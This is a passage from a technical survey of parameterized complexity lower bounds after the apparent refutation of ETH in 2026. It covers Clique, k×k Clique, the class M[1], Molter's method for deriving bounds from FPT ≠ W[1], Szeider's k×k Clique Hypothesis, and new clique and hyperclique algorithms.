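Brunner and colleagues also consider what could replace SH if another algorithm refutes it. If CNF-SAT has a 2^(O(L^α)) algorithm for some constant α < 1, one could still conjecture that its power index is at least some constant β > 0. The proof of the exponent transfer theorem would then rule out 2^(O(N^(β/b−ε))) time. With β = 1/2, for example, planar Hamiltonian Cycle would have no 2^(O(N^(1/4−ε))) algorithm. Lokshtanov's Weak ETH, from 2017, assumes only that the index is positive, and it still rules out a 2^(2^(o(k))) algorithm for Edge Clique Cover.

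If the power index of CNF-SAT is 0, that bound is no longer supported either, so Brunner and colleagues suggest a finer measure. The polylogarithmic power index of a problem is the infimum of all c ≥ 1 for which it has a 2^(O((log L)^c)) algorithm, and it is infinite if no quasipolynomial algorithm exists. If it is infinite for CNF-SAT, Edge Clique Cover has no 2^(k^(O(1))) algorithm. If it is finite, every problem in NP has a quasipolynomial algorithm, because a reduction that enlarges the input polynomially changes (log L)^c by only a constant factor. P = NP holds exactly when the index is 1 and some algorithm achieves it, since 2^(O(log L)) is polynomial in L.

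## Finding a clique of k vertices, and the W-hierarchy

ETH implied that no algorithm could find a clique of k vertices in f(k)·n^(o(k)) time for any computable function f, so the n^(O(k)) exhaustive search was essentially the best possible. An FPT algorithm would beat that bound, so ETH also implied FPT ≠ W[1]. Researchers assume FPT ≠ W[1] whenever they use a reduction from Clique to show that a problem has no FPT algorithm.

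### How ETH implied the bound

The proof turns the search for a large clique into the search for a small clique in a much larger graph. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*, describe a clique as an "amalgamation of local cliques." To find a clique of t vertices in a graph G with n vertices, we divide the vertices into n/r groups of r vertices each. A clique in G consists of one piece (possibly empty) from each group, and each group has at most 2^r possible pieces.

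We now build a graph G′ in which each vertex represents a piece that is itself a clique. To track the total size, each vertex also records how many vertices the earlier groups contribute. We join two vertices of G′ if their pieces come from different groups and together form a clique. If the groups are consecutive, the recorded counts must also be consistent. G′ has at most n²·2^r vertices, and it contains a clique of n/r vertices exactly when G contains a clique of t vertices. For example, with n = 1,000 and r = 20, we look for a clique of 50 vertices in a graph with up to about 10^12 vertices.

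If an algorithm solves Clique in f(k)·n^(o(k)) time, we can run it on G′ with k = n/r. We let r grow slightly more slowly than n, so that n/r grows without limit but f(n/r) is at most n. As long as r is at least log n, G′ has 2^(O(r)) vertices, so the running time is at most n·2^(O(r)·o(n/r)), which is 2^(o(n)). By the equivalences of Impagliazzo and his coauthors, a 2^(o(n)) algorithm for Clique gives one for 3-SAT, so ETH would be false.

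### What the refutation removes

ETH is false, and Clique has a 2^(o(n)) algorithm because Independent Set has one. The argument above therefore no longer leads to a contradiction.

Computational Complexity lists another old consequence of ETH, that Clique takes 2^(Ω(√m)) time on graphs with m edges. That bound is also false. A faster algorithm removes the vertices one at a time, always choosing one with the fewest remaining neighbors. Such a vertex has at most √(2m) remaining neighbors, because otherwise the graph would have more than m edges. When the first vertex of a clique is removed, the rest of the clique is among its remaining neighbors, so it is enough to search n graphs with at most √(2m) vertices each. This takes 2^(o(√m)) time up to a polynomial factor.

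The f(k)·n^(o(k)) bound is now unsupported, but it has not been refuted. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* points out that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to give an f(k)·n^(o(k)) algorithm. A 2^(o(n)) algorithm does not help when k is small. For k = 10 and a million vertices, exhaustive search takes about 2^200 steps, while even a 2^(n/100) algorithm takes 2^10000.

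SH restores part of it through the same construction. Suppose Clique had an algorithm running in 2^(k^c)·n^(O(k^(1−ε))) time for constants c and ε > 0. With groups of r = n^(1−δ) vertices, k becomes n^δ, and the two factors become 2^(n^(cδ)) and 2^(O(n^(1−δε))). If δ is less than 1/c, both exponents are smaller than n by a fixed power, and SH rules out such a running time for Clique, as it does for Vertex Cover. SH therefore excludes a running time such as 2^(k^100)·n^(√k). The argument fails if the factor f(k) grows faster than every 2^(k^c), as 2^(2^k) does, so it does not show that SH implies FPT ≠ W[1]. Szeider's k×k Clique Hypothesis implies both FPT ≠ W[1] and the full f(k)·n^(o(k)) bound.

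The refutation does not affect W[1]-hardness proofs. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it, and the usual proof is a reduction from Clique in which the new parameter depends only on k. Such a reduction shows, without assuming ETH, that an FPT algorithm for the problem would give one for Clique. As before, it rules out an FPT algorithm for the problem only if Clique has none. ETH was one reason to believe that Clique has none, and the main remaining reason is that nobody has found an FPT algorithm for Clique or any other W[1]-hard problem.

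Lower bounds for constant-depth circuits also provide unconditional evidence that Clique is hard. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" gates, each with any number of inputs. Exhaustive search for a k-clique can be written as such a circuit with two layers and about n^k gates. Rossman proved in 2008 that for constant k, circuits of any fixed depth need more than n^(k/4) gates. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* proves an n^(Ω(k)) lower bound that also covers cliques whose size is a small power of n. However, constant-depth circuits need a superpolynomial number of gates just to determine whether a string has an odd number of ones. The October algorithms rely on adding and subtracting huge numbers of terms, so these lower bounds are weak evidence against a similar algorithm for Clique.

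### Three versions of ETH and the class M[1]

A finer version of ETH is equivalent to a statement about parameterized classes, and its failure has a consequence inside W[1]. To state that consequence, we need to distinguish three versions of ETH. Let h(n) be the exponent in an algorithm's running time. A cutoff for h is a function T such that h(n) ≤ n/j for every positive integer j and every n ≥ T(j). Every h that is o(n) has a cutoff, and if at least one of its cutoffs is computable, h is an effective o(n).

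| Version | What it claims about 3-SAT | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Original ETH | For some c > 0, no algorithm runs in 2^(cn) time | A 2^(cn) algorithm for each c > 0, possibly a different one each time |
| Uniform ETH | No algorithm runs in 2^(o(n)) time | One algorithm whose exponent is o(n) |
| Strongly uniform ETH | No algorithm runs in 2^(h(n)) time with h an effective o(n) | One algorithm whose exponent has a computable cutoff |

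The original version implies the uniform one, which implies the strongly uniform one, so the strongly uniform version is the hardest to refute. Kintali's theorem gives an algorithm for each ε and, as stated, refutes only the original version.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's theorems refute all three. They give an exponent for 3-SAT of at most C·n·log log n/√log n, for some fixed integer C. This bound is below n/j once √log n/log log n exceeds Cj, and a program can compute the value of n beyond which that holds. With C = 1 and base-2 logarithms, the cutoffs are T(1) = 2^16, T(2) = 2^256 and T(16) = 2^65536. These numbers are enormous, but the definition only requires them to be computable.

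Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum wrote that they believed the three versions to be true "and hence equivalent." All three are false, which also makes them equivalent. The distinction between them still matters for other problems, since the same paper proves that some have a 2^(εn) algorithm for every ε > 0 but no single 2^(o(n)) algorithm.

Each version of ETH implied that Clique is outside a matching version of FPT. Strongly uniform ETH ruled out f(k)·n^c algorithms with computable f, and uniform ETH ruled them out for every f. The original version ruled out even a separate algorithm for each k, as long as all of them have the same exponent c. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum proved this last result by merging the separate algorithms into one. The merged algorithm runs the first n programs from a list of all possible programs in parallel until one outputs a clique of size k. Most of these programs are useless,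 but their wrong outputs can be rejected because a clique is easy to check. ETH no longer supports any of the three exclusions.

Strongly uniform ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class of parameterized problems contained in W[1]. The standard complete problem for M[1] is a "miniaturized" form of satisfiability. The input is a 3-CNF formula with n variables, padded with meaningless symbols to length N, and the parameter k is n/log₂ N, rounded up. For example, a formula with 200 variables padded to length 2^20, or about a million, has k = 10. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps, which can be as many as N^k, so exhaustive search is too slow for an FPT algorithm, just as it is for Clique.

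The October algorithms solve this problem in FPT time. If n ≥ T(k), the exponent h(n) is at most n/k, which is at most log₂ N, so the exponential factor is at most N. If n < T(k), trying every assignment takes at most 2^(T(k)) steps, which is a computable function of k. In both cases the running time is a function of k times a polynomial in N, so FPT = M[1] with no unproved assumption.

We now have FPT = M[1] ⊆ W[1], and W[1] may still be larger than FPT. Before the refutation, researchers asked whether FPT ≠ W[1] implies ETH. Because ETH is false, a proof of that implication would show that FPT = W[1] and put Clique in FPT.

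### Deriving running-time bounds from FPT ≠ W[1]

FPT ≠ W[1] seems too coarse to replace ETH, because most of the lower bounds that rested on ETH concern problems that are already FPT. Letting the parameter grow slowly with the input size solves this. Cai and Juedes used this idea in 2003 for every level of the W-hierarchy, the sequence of classes W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … of apparently increasingly hard problems. For each level W[t], they found an FPT problem for which a subexponential dependence on the parameter would imply FPT = W[t]. Molter turned the idea into a general method for recovering bounds that had rested on ETH.

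Molter's reductions from Clique allow the new parameter p to depend on n as well as k, provided that p ≤ g(k)·log₂ n for a computable function g. Suppose the target problem has an algorithm running in 2^(cp) time, up to a polynomial factor. The exponential factor can then be as large as n^(c·g(k)), whose exponent grows with k, so we learn nothing about Clique.

Now suppose the algorithm takes 2^(h(p)) time, where h is effectively o(p) with cutoff T. We use the cutoff for j = g(k) and consider two cases.

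- If p ≥ T(g(k)), then h(p) ≤ p/g(k) ≤ log₂ n. The exponential factor is at most n.
- If p < T(g(k)), then p is below a number that depends only on k. The exponential factor is therefore at most a computable function of k, however large n is.

Either way, the reduction followed by the algorithm solves Clique in FPT time. If FPT ≠ W[1], no such algorithm exists.

For example, let h(p) = p/log₂ p and g(k) = k. The cutoff is T(j) = 2^j, which is 1,024 for k = 10. The exponential factor is at most n above this cutoff, and the exponent is at most about 102 below it.

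With an ordinary o(p), a cutoff still exists for each k, but it may not be computable. The bound in the second case could then be an uncomputable function of k, while the definition of FPT requires a computable one. To exclude every o(p) exponent, one would have to assume that Clique has no f(k)·n^c algorithm even for uncomputable f. Requiring a computable cutoff matters little in practice, because an explicit exponent such as p/log p has one.

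A tighter reduction gives a stronger bound. If p ≤ a·log₂ n + g(k) for a constant a, then 2^(cp) is at most 2^(c·g(k))·n^(ca), and the exponent of n no longer depends on k. So if FPT ≠ W[1], no 2^(O(p)) algorithm exists.

The method also works for exponents that are not linear in p. Molter uses it to recover several bounds with exponent p log p and many for width parameters such as treewidth. In one case, Distinct Vectors, the new bound is stronger than the old one. The problem is to find p columns of a binary matrix that are enough to tell all its rows apart. Molter combines two published reductions to turn Clique instances into Distinct Vectors instances with 2^p ≤ g(k)·(1 + log₂ n). This rules out 2^(O(2^(γp))) time for every γ < 1, whereas the published bound from ETH covered only γ < 1/2.

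### CNF-SAT and Hitting Set

The method gives a lower bound for CNF-SAT with clauses of any width. A CNF formula for Clique numbers the n vertices in binary and uses k blocks of ⌈log₂ n⌉ variables. Each block encodes the number of one chosen vertex. A separate clause forbids each bad pattern, such as an unused number, the same vertex in two blocks, or two non-adjacent vertices.

In a path whose three vertices are numbered 00, 01 and 10, in that order, with k = 2, the pattern 0010 selects the two ends, which are not adjacent. The clause (x₁ or x₂ or ¬x₃ or x₄) is false only on this pattern, so adding it to the formula forbids exactly that choice.

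The formula has p = k⌈log₂ n⌉ variables, so it meets Molter's condition. If FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm solves CNF-SAT on p variables in time 2^(o(p)) times a polynomial in the formula's length, where the o(p) is effective. Cai and Juedes's work already implied this bound.

The October algorithms achieve such a running time when the clause width is fixed. The formulas that come from Clique can have on the order of k²n² clauses, and a clause can have 2⌈log₂ n⌉ literals, a fraction 2/k of all the variables. Splitting these clauses into short ones, or linking them with the chain construction from Exact-One Hitting Set, can add more than n² variables, which would make the new algorithms far slower than checking all n^k choices. An algorithm that handled clauses of any width with the same small saving would put Clique in FPT.

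This bound is weaker than the conjecture that CNF-SAT needs about 2^n time, since it allows a running time of 1.01^n. But it follows from an assumption that researchers trusted independently of SETH.

It also leads to a bound for Hitting Set of the same form as the one we no longer have for Clique. Let t be the number of elements we may select and u the number available. We turn the formula above into a Hitting Set instance as follows.

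1. Divide the p variables into t blocks. Create one element for each assignment to each block, which gives about u = t·2^(p/t) elements.
2. For each block, add a set containing all its elements. Any selection of t elements that meets all these sets has exactly one element per block, so it describes an assignment to all the variables.
3. For each clause, add a set containing the elements that make at least one of its literals true. The selection meets all these sets exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

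Since p is about k log₂ n, u is about t·n^(k/t). Suppose an algorithm solves Hitting Set in f(t)·u^(o(t)) time, up to a polynomial in the input length and with a computable cutoff. Then u^(o(t)) contributes an exponent of k·o(t)/t to n, which we can make smaller than 1 by choosing t large enough compared with k. Because t depends only on k, this gives an FPT algorithm for Clique.

So FPT ≠ W[1] implies the bound for Hitting Set but is not known to imply it for Clique. The difference is that a single set in Hitting Set can express a clause of any length, while an edge in a graph expresses a condition on only two vertices. Molter reports that earlier work proved the same kind of bound for Set Cover and for Dominating Set, the standard W[2]-complete problem.

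For Dominating Set, SETH had given a more precise bound. Pătraşcu and Williams proved that finding a dominating set of k vertices in n^(k−ε) time, for any k ≥ 3 and ε > 0, would refute SETH. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* notes that such an algorithm would also refute the k-Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which is still open. The conjecture is that, given k lists of n binary vectors each, it takes about n^k time to decide whether one can choose a vector from each list so that no coordinate is 1 in all the chosen vectors.

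### Faster clique algorithms for fixed k

In November 2026, researchers also refuted two conjectures about the exact exponent of n when k is a constant. The first was the k-Clique Hypothesis, which rests on an algorithm that Nešetřil and Poljak published in 1985. When k is divisible by 3, the algorithm builds a graph with a vertex for each clique of k/3 vertices, and joins two of these vertices if their cliques together form a clique of 2k/3 vertices. A triangle in this graph is a k-clique in the original graph. The new graph has up to n^(k/3) vertices, and the algorithm finds triangles in it by multiplying matrices. If multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^ω steps, the algorithm takes about n^(ωk/3) steps. OpenAI proved in 2026 that ω ≤ 9/4, so this is at most about n^(0.75k).

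The k-Clique Hypothesis held that the factor ω/3 in the exponent is the best possible. As stated in *Finding Small Satisfying Assignments Faster Than Brute Force* (2020), it rules out f(k)·n^((ω/3−ε)k+c) time for all positive constants ε and c. Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted it in *The k-Clique Hypothesis Is Dead, for Good*. According to *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), their algorithm runs in n^((ω/3−δ)k) time for every sufficiently large fixed k, where δ > 0 does not depend on k. The saving is relative to the true value of ω, so it would remain even if ω were 2, its smallest possible value.

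A follow-up paper, *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space* (2026), gives an algorithm that solves k-Clique for every fixed k ≥ 6 in O(n^(k−0.03)) time using only O(log n) memory. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the main construction.

The Hyperclique Hypothesis concerned h-uniform hypergraphs, in which every edge joins h vertices. A hyperclique is a set of vertices in which every h form an edge. Lincoln, Vassilevska Williams and Williams conjectured in 2018 that for constants k > h ≥ 3, finding a hyperclique of k vertices takes n^(k−o(1)) time. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in O(n^((1−ε)k)) time for a constant ε > 0 that depends only on h. Fischer credits the result almost entirely to AI.

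For h = 3 and k = 4, Fischer's algorithm has to compute a sum of products A_xyz·B_xyw·C_xzw·D_yzw over all choices of four vertices x, y, z and w. Each factor is 1 if its three vertices form an edge and 0 otherwise. Earlier work had proved that algorithms of a broad algebraic type need about n⁴ steps if they always combine the four arrays in the same order, such as (AB)(CD). Fischer avoids this limit by splitting the sum into parts and using different orders for different parts. The splitting relies on an identity that is easy to check for ordinary numbers:

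uv + u′v′ = uv′ + u′v + (u − u′)(v − v′).

Fischer applies a version of this identity for matrices. Dividing the possible values of two of the vertices into q classes each would normally give q² smaller sums. The identity regroups them into q main sums and q(q−1)/2 correction sums, for a total of 55 instead of 100 when q = 10, but the entries of the arrays become larger matrices. The algorithm repeats this step, then evaluates each part by matrix multiplication in whichever order is faster.

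Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT contains the q = 2 case of the same identity, and its algorithm also chooses an efficient order for each term separately. In *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection*, Abboud, Akmal and colleagues (2026) trace the faster algorithms for cliques and hypercliques to ideas behind that year's breakthroughs, including the satisfiability algorithms. The results share a technique, but the failure of ETH does not itself imply that either clique hypothesis is false.

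Fischer's version for h = 3 takes O(n^3.99999) time to find a hyperclique of four vertices. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) lowered this to O(n^3.957) with a different method. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) gives another refutation.

None of these algorithms comes close to n^(o(k)) time. Fischer's algorithm extends to larger k by dividing the k vertices into h + 1 blocks and treating each block as a single vertex. It therefore saves the same fraction of the exponent for every k divisible by h + 1. The algorithm of Vassilevska Williams and Zamir likewise lowers the factor in front of k by a constant. To reach n^(o(k)), that factor would have to tend to zero as k grows.

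The hyperclique algorithms give a new result for Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a 3-CNF formula as possible. The October algorithms solve it in subexponential time only for formulas with few clauses per variable. A reduction that Williams published in 2007 divides the n variables into four groups and creates a vertex for each of the 2^(n/4) assignments to each group. Each clause involves at most three groups, so the reduction guesses how many clauses each triple of groups should satisfy and joins three vertices in an edge if their assignments satisfy that number. A hyperclique of four vertices then gives an assignment that achieves all the guessed numbers, and there are only polynomially many guesses. On this hypergraph of O(2^(n/4)) vertices, the algorithm of Chan and colleagues solves Max-3-SAT in O(2^(0.99n)) time for any number of clauses. No earlier algorithm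 had reduced the exponent of exhaustive search by a constant factor.

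## Problems whose exponent is k log k

In Clique, the number of vertices n can grow while k stays fixed, but in k×k Clique, n is always k². The vertices are arranged in k rows and k columns, and the problem is to decide whether the graph has a clique with one vertex from each row. Exhaustive search tries k^k = 2^(k log₂ k) selections. For k = 16 this is 2^64, or about 10^19, while an algorithm running in 2^k time would take 65,536 steps.

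Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh used this problem in 2011, in *Slightly Superexponential Parameterized Problems*, to explain why some parameterized problems seemed to have no algorithm faster than 2^(O(k log k)). Several of them concern graphs of small treewidth. Bonnet contrasts Hamiltonian Cycle and Feedback Vertex Set, which have 2^(O(t)) algorithms at treewidth t (up to a polynomial factor), with Chromatic Number, Disjoint Paths and Cycle Packing, for which 2^(O(t log t)) is still the best known. The logarithm comes from the information the algorithm has to store. For Chromatic Number, it stores which vertices of the current bag share a color, and there are t^(O(t)) ways to divide t vertices into color classes.

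### The reduction from 3-SAT

The proof that ETH implies a 2^(Ω(k log k)) lower bound for k×k Clique first turns a 3-CNF formula of size s into a graph with N = O(s) vertices that is 3-colorable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It then divides the vertices into k groups of about N/k, with k chosen so that 3^(N/k) is about k.

Each group then has at most k colorings, which become the vertices of one row of the grid. If a group has fewer than k valid colorings, isolated vertices fill the rest of the row. Two vertices in different rows are adjacent if their colorings together give no edge of the original graph the same color at both ends. Every edge of that graph lies inside one group or between two groups, so choosing one coloring per group gives a valid coloring of the whole graph exactly when the chosen vertices form a clique.

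For example, a graph with 324 vertices can be split into 81 groups of four, each with at most 3^4 = 81 colorings. Exhaustive search on the 81×81 grid tries 81^81 = 3^324 selections, which is the number of ways to assign three colors to the original graph's vertices. The proof uses 3-Coloring because a clause can involve variables from three groups, while an edge of the grid graph can relate only two.

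k log₂ k is about N log₂ 3, so k log k is O(s). A 2^(o(k log k)) algorithm for k×k Clique would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(s)) time, which ETH ruled out.

### Why SH does not restore the bound

As with Graph Homomorphism, SH is not enough to exclude a 2^(O(k)) algorithm for k×k Clique. Since k = O(s/log s), such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(s/log s)) time, which SH permits. The exponent transfer theorem excludes only 2^(O(k^(1−ε))) time. Brunner and colleagues obtain the same weaker lower bound for Chromatic Number and Disjoint Paths parameterized by treewidth.

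An algorithm for k×k Clique that runs in 2^(o(k√log k)) time, such as a 2^(O(k)) algorithm, would still be remarkable, because through the reduction it would beat the 2^(O(s/√log s)) algorithms from October. But the reduction no longer gives any reason to doubt that an algorithm exists with an exponent between k√log k and k log k.

The instances that the reduction produces have become easier. Given the underlying coloring problem, one can write it as a formula with O(k log k) variables and clauses and solve it in 2^(O(k√log k)) time. If k×k Clique needs 2^(Ω(k log k)) time, its hard instances must be ones that this reduction does not produce.

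### Why the October algorithms do not refute it

Using the new satisfiability algorithms on an arbitrary k×k grid requires writing the grid as a formula, and both natural ways of doing so fail.

The compact encoding is the binary encoding for Clique, which here uses k log₂ k variables. Each pair of nonadjacent vertices becomes a clause with 2 log₂ k literals. Clauses that long cancel the saving in Anthropic's bound, and splitting them into short clauses can add k⁴ variables or more.

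The other encoding has one variable for every cell of the grid, or k² in total. Each nonadjacent pair then becomes a clause with two literals, but even saving a factor of √log k leaves an exponent far above k log k. For k = 1,024, this encoding has more than a million variables, while the previous one has 10,240 variables and clauses of 20 literals.

Szeider applied the tensor-network theorem from the appendix of OpenAI's paper directly to the grid, without using formulas. Molter reports that this gives a 2^(o(k log k)) algorithm when only o(k√log k) pairs of rows contain two nonadjacent vertices. The other pairs impose no condition. Since a grid has k(k−1)/2 pairs of rows, the algorithm covers only instances in which almost all pairs are unconstrained.

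A rough calculation explains the threshold. A condition between two rows involves about log k bits, and the tensor-network method divides the exponent by about √log k. With q constrained pairs, the exponent is on the order of q·log k/√log k = q√log k, which is smaller than k log k only when q is smaller than k√log k. The speedup is probably of theoretical interest only, since the k-SAT algorithm from the same appendix searches exhaustively on every input smaller than the enormous size Szeider calculated in his earlier note.

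The algorithm that refuted the k-Clique Hypothesis in November does not help either. Brunner and colleagues point out that on a k×k grid it improves only the constant in front of k log k.

### Szeider's hypothesis

On 30 October 2026, four days after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider's technical note *After ETH: the k×k Clique Hypothesis* proposed adopting the old lower bound as an assumption. The hypothesis is that no deterministic algorithm solves k×k Clique in 2^(o(k log k)) time. An algorithm running in 2^(0.01·k log k) time would be consistent with it.

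The hypothesis is useful because many of the old proofs passed through k×k Clique, and the later steps of those proofs are still valid. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a k×k grid into an instance of another problem with parameter p = O(k). A 2^(o(p log p)) algorithm for that problem would then solve k×k Clique in 2^(o(k log k)) time. Among the bounds that Szeider recovers are those for three problems:

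- In Line Distortion, the task is to place the vertices of a graph on a line so that the distance between any two is at least their distance in the graph and at most d times that distance. A path has a placement with d = 1, while a cycle of four vertices needs d = 3. The hypothesis excludes 2^(o(d log d)) time.
- Cycle Packing asks for a given number of cycles, no two of which share a vertex. If the input comes with a path decomposition of width p, the hypothesis excludes 2^(o(p log p)) time.
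- Vertex-Disjoint Paths asks for paths that connect given pairs of vertices without sharing any vertex. The bound is the same as for Cycle Packing.

In the reduction to Chromatic Number, which Bonnet illustrates, a coloring represents a choice of cells. The reduction starts from a version of k×k Clique in which the clique must also use every column exactly once, so that it describes a permutation. Randomly shuffling the cells within each row turns the ordinary version into this one. The k vertices of a clique land in different columns with probability k!/k^k, which is more than 1/e^k, so about e^k attempts are enough. The hypothesis concerns deterministic algorithms, so the proof instead uses a systematic list of 2^(O(k log log k)) rearrangements, a number that is still 2^(o(k log k)).

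The new graph has one vertex for each row and one for each column. The k row vertices are adjacent to each other, and so are the k column vertices. An extra vertex is adjacent to all of these, so it uses one of the k + 1 colors and leaves k for the rows and columns to share. Each row then has the same color as exactly one column, and this matching is the permutation.

The reduction must still prevent the permutation from selecting two nonadjacent cells, say column j in row i and column j′ in row i′. For each such pair, it adds two adjacent vertices u and u′. It joins u to row i and to every column except j, and u′ to row i′ and to every column except j′. If row i has the color of column j, u can only take the color of the extra vertex. Likewise, u′ can only take that color if row i′ has the color of column j′. If the permutation selects both cells, u and u′ therefore need the same color,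 which is impossible because they are adjacent.

Deleting the 2k + 1 vertices for the rows, the columns and the extra color leaves only disjoint edges, so the treewidth is at most 2k + 2. Under the hypothesis, therefore, no algorithm solves Chromatic Number on graphs of treewidth t in 2^(o(t log t)) time, up to a polynomial factor.

Researchers were still proving bounds of this kind from ETH shortly before its refutation. Esmer and Marx studied H-Partition, which asks whether the vertices of a graph can be divided into copies of a fixed graph H. Assuming ETH, they ruled out 2^(o(t log t))-time algorithms on graphs of treewidth t whenever H has a 2-connected component that is not a clique, for example when H is a four-vertex cycle. This bound is now unsupported. Szeider's hypothesis would restore it if a reduction from k×k Clique to H-Partition kept the treewidth at O(k).

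### From k×k Clique to ordinary Clique

The hypothesis also implies that Clique has no F(k)·n^(o(k)) algorithm for any computable function F. The proof is similar to the one from ETH. We divide the rows of a K×K grid into k groups of K/k rows each and build a new graph, in which each vertex represents a clique with one vertex from every row of a group. Two vertices are adjacent if their cliques together form a larger clique.

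The new graph has n ≤ k·K^(K/k) vertices, and it contains a clique of k vertices exactly when the grid contains a clique with one vertex per row. With K = 1,000 and k = 10, each group has up to 1,000^100 = 10^300 choices, but the clique has only ten vertices.

Suppose that Clique has an F(k)·n^(o(k)) algorithm. We let k grow with K, but slowly enough that F(k) stays below K. Since log n is about (K log K)/k, the factor n^(o(k)) is 2^(o(K log K)). Building the graph also takes 2^(o(K log K)) time because k tends to infinity. The algorithm would therefore refute the hypothesis. An FPT algorithm for Clique would do the same, so the hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1].

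No proof of the converse is known. To use an algorithm for k×k Clique on an ordinary graph, one could pad the graph to a square grid, but the number of rows would grow with the number of vertices. Searching for a ten-vertex clique in a million-vertex graph would become a problem with up to a million rows.

### What FPT ≠ W[1] recovers

Molter recovers many of the same bounds from the weaker assumption FPT ≠ W[1]. From here on, n is again the number of vertices of an ordinary graph, and k is the size of the clique sought. If Clique reduces to a problem with parameter p so that p log p ≤ g(k)·log n for some computable g, Molter's method rules out solving that problem in 2^(o(p log p)) time, where the o(·) is effective.

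| Problem and parameter | Excluded under ETH | Excluded under FPT ≠ W[1] |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation Hitting, grid with D rows | 2^(o(D log D)) | 2^(o(D log D)), effective |
| Line Distortion, distortion d | 2^(o(d log d)) | 2^(o(d log d)), effective |
| Vertex-Disjoint Paths, given path decomposition of width p | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(o(p log p)), effective |
| Cycle Packing, given path decomposition of width p | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(o(p log p)), effective |
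| Maximum Cycle Cover, given path decomposition of width p | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(o(p log p)), effective |
| Chromatic Number, treewidth t | 2^(o(t log t)) | 2^(o(t log t)), effective |
| Chromatic Number, vertex cover number p | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(O(p)) |
| Closest String, distance d | 2^(o(d log d)) | 2^(o(d)), effective |
| Integer Programming Feasibility, p equations | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(o(p)), effective |

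Permutation Hitting is the source of four other entries. Its input is a D×D grid and a list of sets of cells. The question is whether one can choose D cells, one in each row and one in each column, so that every set on the list contains a chosen cell.

Molter's reduction begins with the CNF formula that describes a clique in binary, with m = k⌈log₂ n⌉ variables. It splits the variables into groups of ⌊(log₂ m)/2⌋ and gives each group its own row. As in the reduction to Hitting Set, each cell represents an assignment to a group, and each clause becomes a set. A choice of one cell per row that meets all the sets is a satisfying assignment, and recoloring the cells, much like the shuffling described above, turns this choice into a permutation. For k = 10 and n = 2^20, 200 variables in groups of three give 67 rows with eight assignments each. In general, D is O(m/log m), so D log D is O(k log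 n), as the method requires.

The same construction does not produce a k×k Clique instance, because a clause about two clique vertices can involve variables from many rows, while an edge joins vertices from only two.

Molter reduces Permutation Hitting to Line Distortion, Vertex-Disjoint Paths, Cycle Packing and Maximum Cycle Cover, where the goal is to cover all vertices with as many disjoint cycles as possible. In each case the new parameter is O(D). For Line Distortion, the placement on the line encodes an order of 5D + 2 symbols, in which the symbol for each row is next to the symbol for its chosen column. Each set on the list produces D tests, one per row, and each test needs its own gap between two neighboring symbols. A chain of auxiliary symbols provides D − 1 gaps that can hold any test, so at least one test must use a gap between a row and its chosen column. It fits there only if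 that cell belongs to the set. The resulting graph is bipartite and has a placement with distortion 10D + 5 exactly when a suitable permutation exists.

For Chromatic Number by treewidth, Molter adapts an existing reduction by letting the number of colors grow. With q colors, recording a choice among M possibilities takes about log M/log q vertices. Three colors would give a treewidth on the order of log M, which is too large by a factor of log log M. Molter therefore sets q to about √log M. The construction needs q extra vertices in every bag, but these are few by comparison, so the treewidth t satisfies t log t = O(log M), as required.

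### Where the logarithm gets lost

The vertex cover number p of a graph is the size of its smallest vertex cover. For Chromatic Number parameterized by p, Molter writes the binary names of the k clique vertices under one another, forming a table with k rows and about log₂ n columns. The reduction guesses how often each column pattern occurs within each block of columns, and the coloring determines how the patterns are arranged. This keeps p at most 4 log₂ n plus a function of k, which is small enough for the stronger form of Molter's method to exclude 2^(O(p)) time. The result does not exclude a running time such as 2^(p log log p), which ETH did. Recovering the old bound would require p to be smaller by a factor of about log log n. The treewidth result does not close this gap, since a graph of small treewidth can have a large vertex cover number.

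The loss is greater for Closest String, which asks for a string that differs from each of several given strings of equal length in at most d positions. Molter reduces CNF-SAT to this problem with one position per variable. For three variables, the clause (x₁ or ¬x₃) becomes the four strings 1a0, 1b0, 1c0 and 1d0. A solution with d = 2 must agree with each of them in at least one position. It has only three positions, so at least one of the letters a, b, c and d does not occur in it. It must therefore agree with the string containing that letter at position 1 or 3, which satisfies the clause. Here d is proportional to the number of variables, which is k log n up to rounding, so the method yields only 2^(o(d)).

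The original proof gained the extra logarithm by using each position in a string to represent a row of a grid, and the symbol at that position to represent the chosen column. A string has one symbol per position, so it can represent a set of cells only if the set has at most one cell in each row. Under ETH, the bound for Permutation Hitting held even with this restriction. Molter's sets can contain several cells from the same row, and it is still open whether FPT ≠ W[1] implies the bound for the restricted version. A proof that it does would also restore the full bound for Closest String.

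Integer Programming Feasibility is the problem of finding nonnegative integers that satisfy p linear equations. Lin's reduction encodes a clique in O(k³ log n) equations, so p is again within the limit but p log p exceeds it. Molter's bound does hold for equations in which every coefficient is 0 or 1 and every right-hand side is 1.

### Choosing between the two premises

Szeider's hypothesis is a riskier assumption than FPT ≠ W[1]. It fixes the exponent for k×k Clique up to a constant factor, so an algorithm running in 2^(k log k/log log k) time would refute it. The October algorithms achieved a similar saving for 3-SAT, and Szeider's special case shows that their method already works on some grids. Before October, the main theoretical reason to believe the k×k Clique bound was ETH. Refuting FPT ≠ W[1] would require a much stronger result, an FPT algorithm for Clique.

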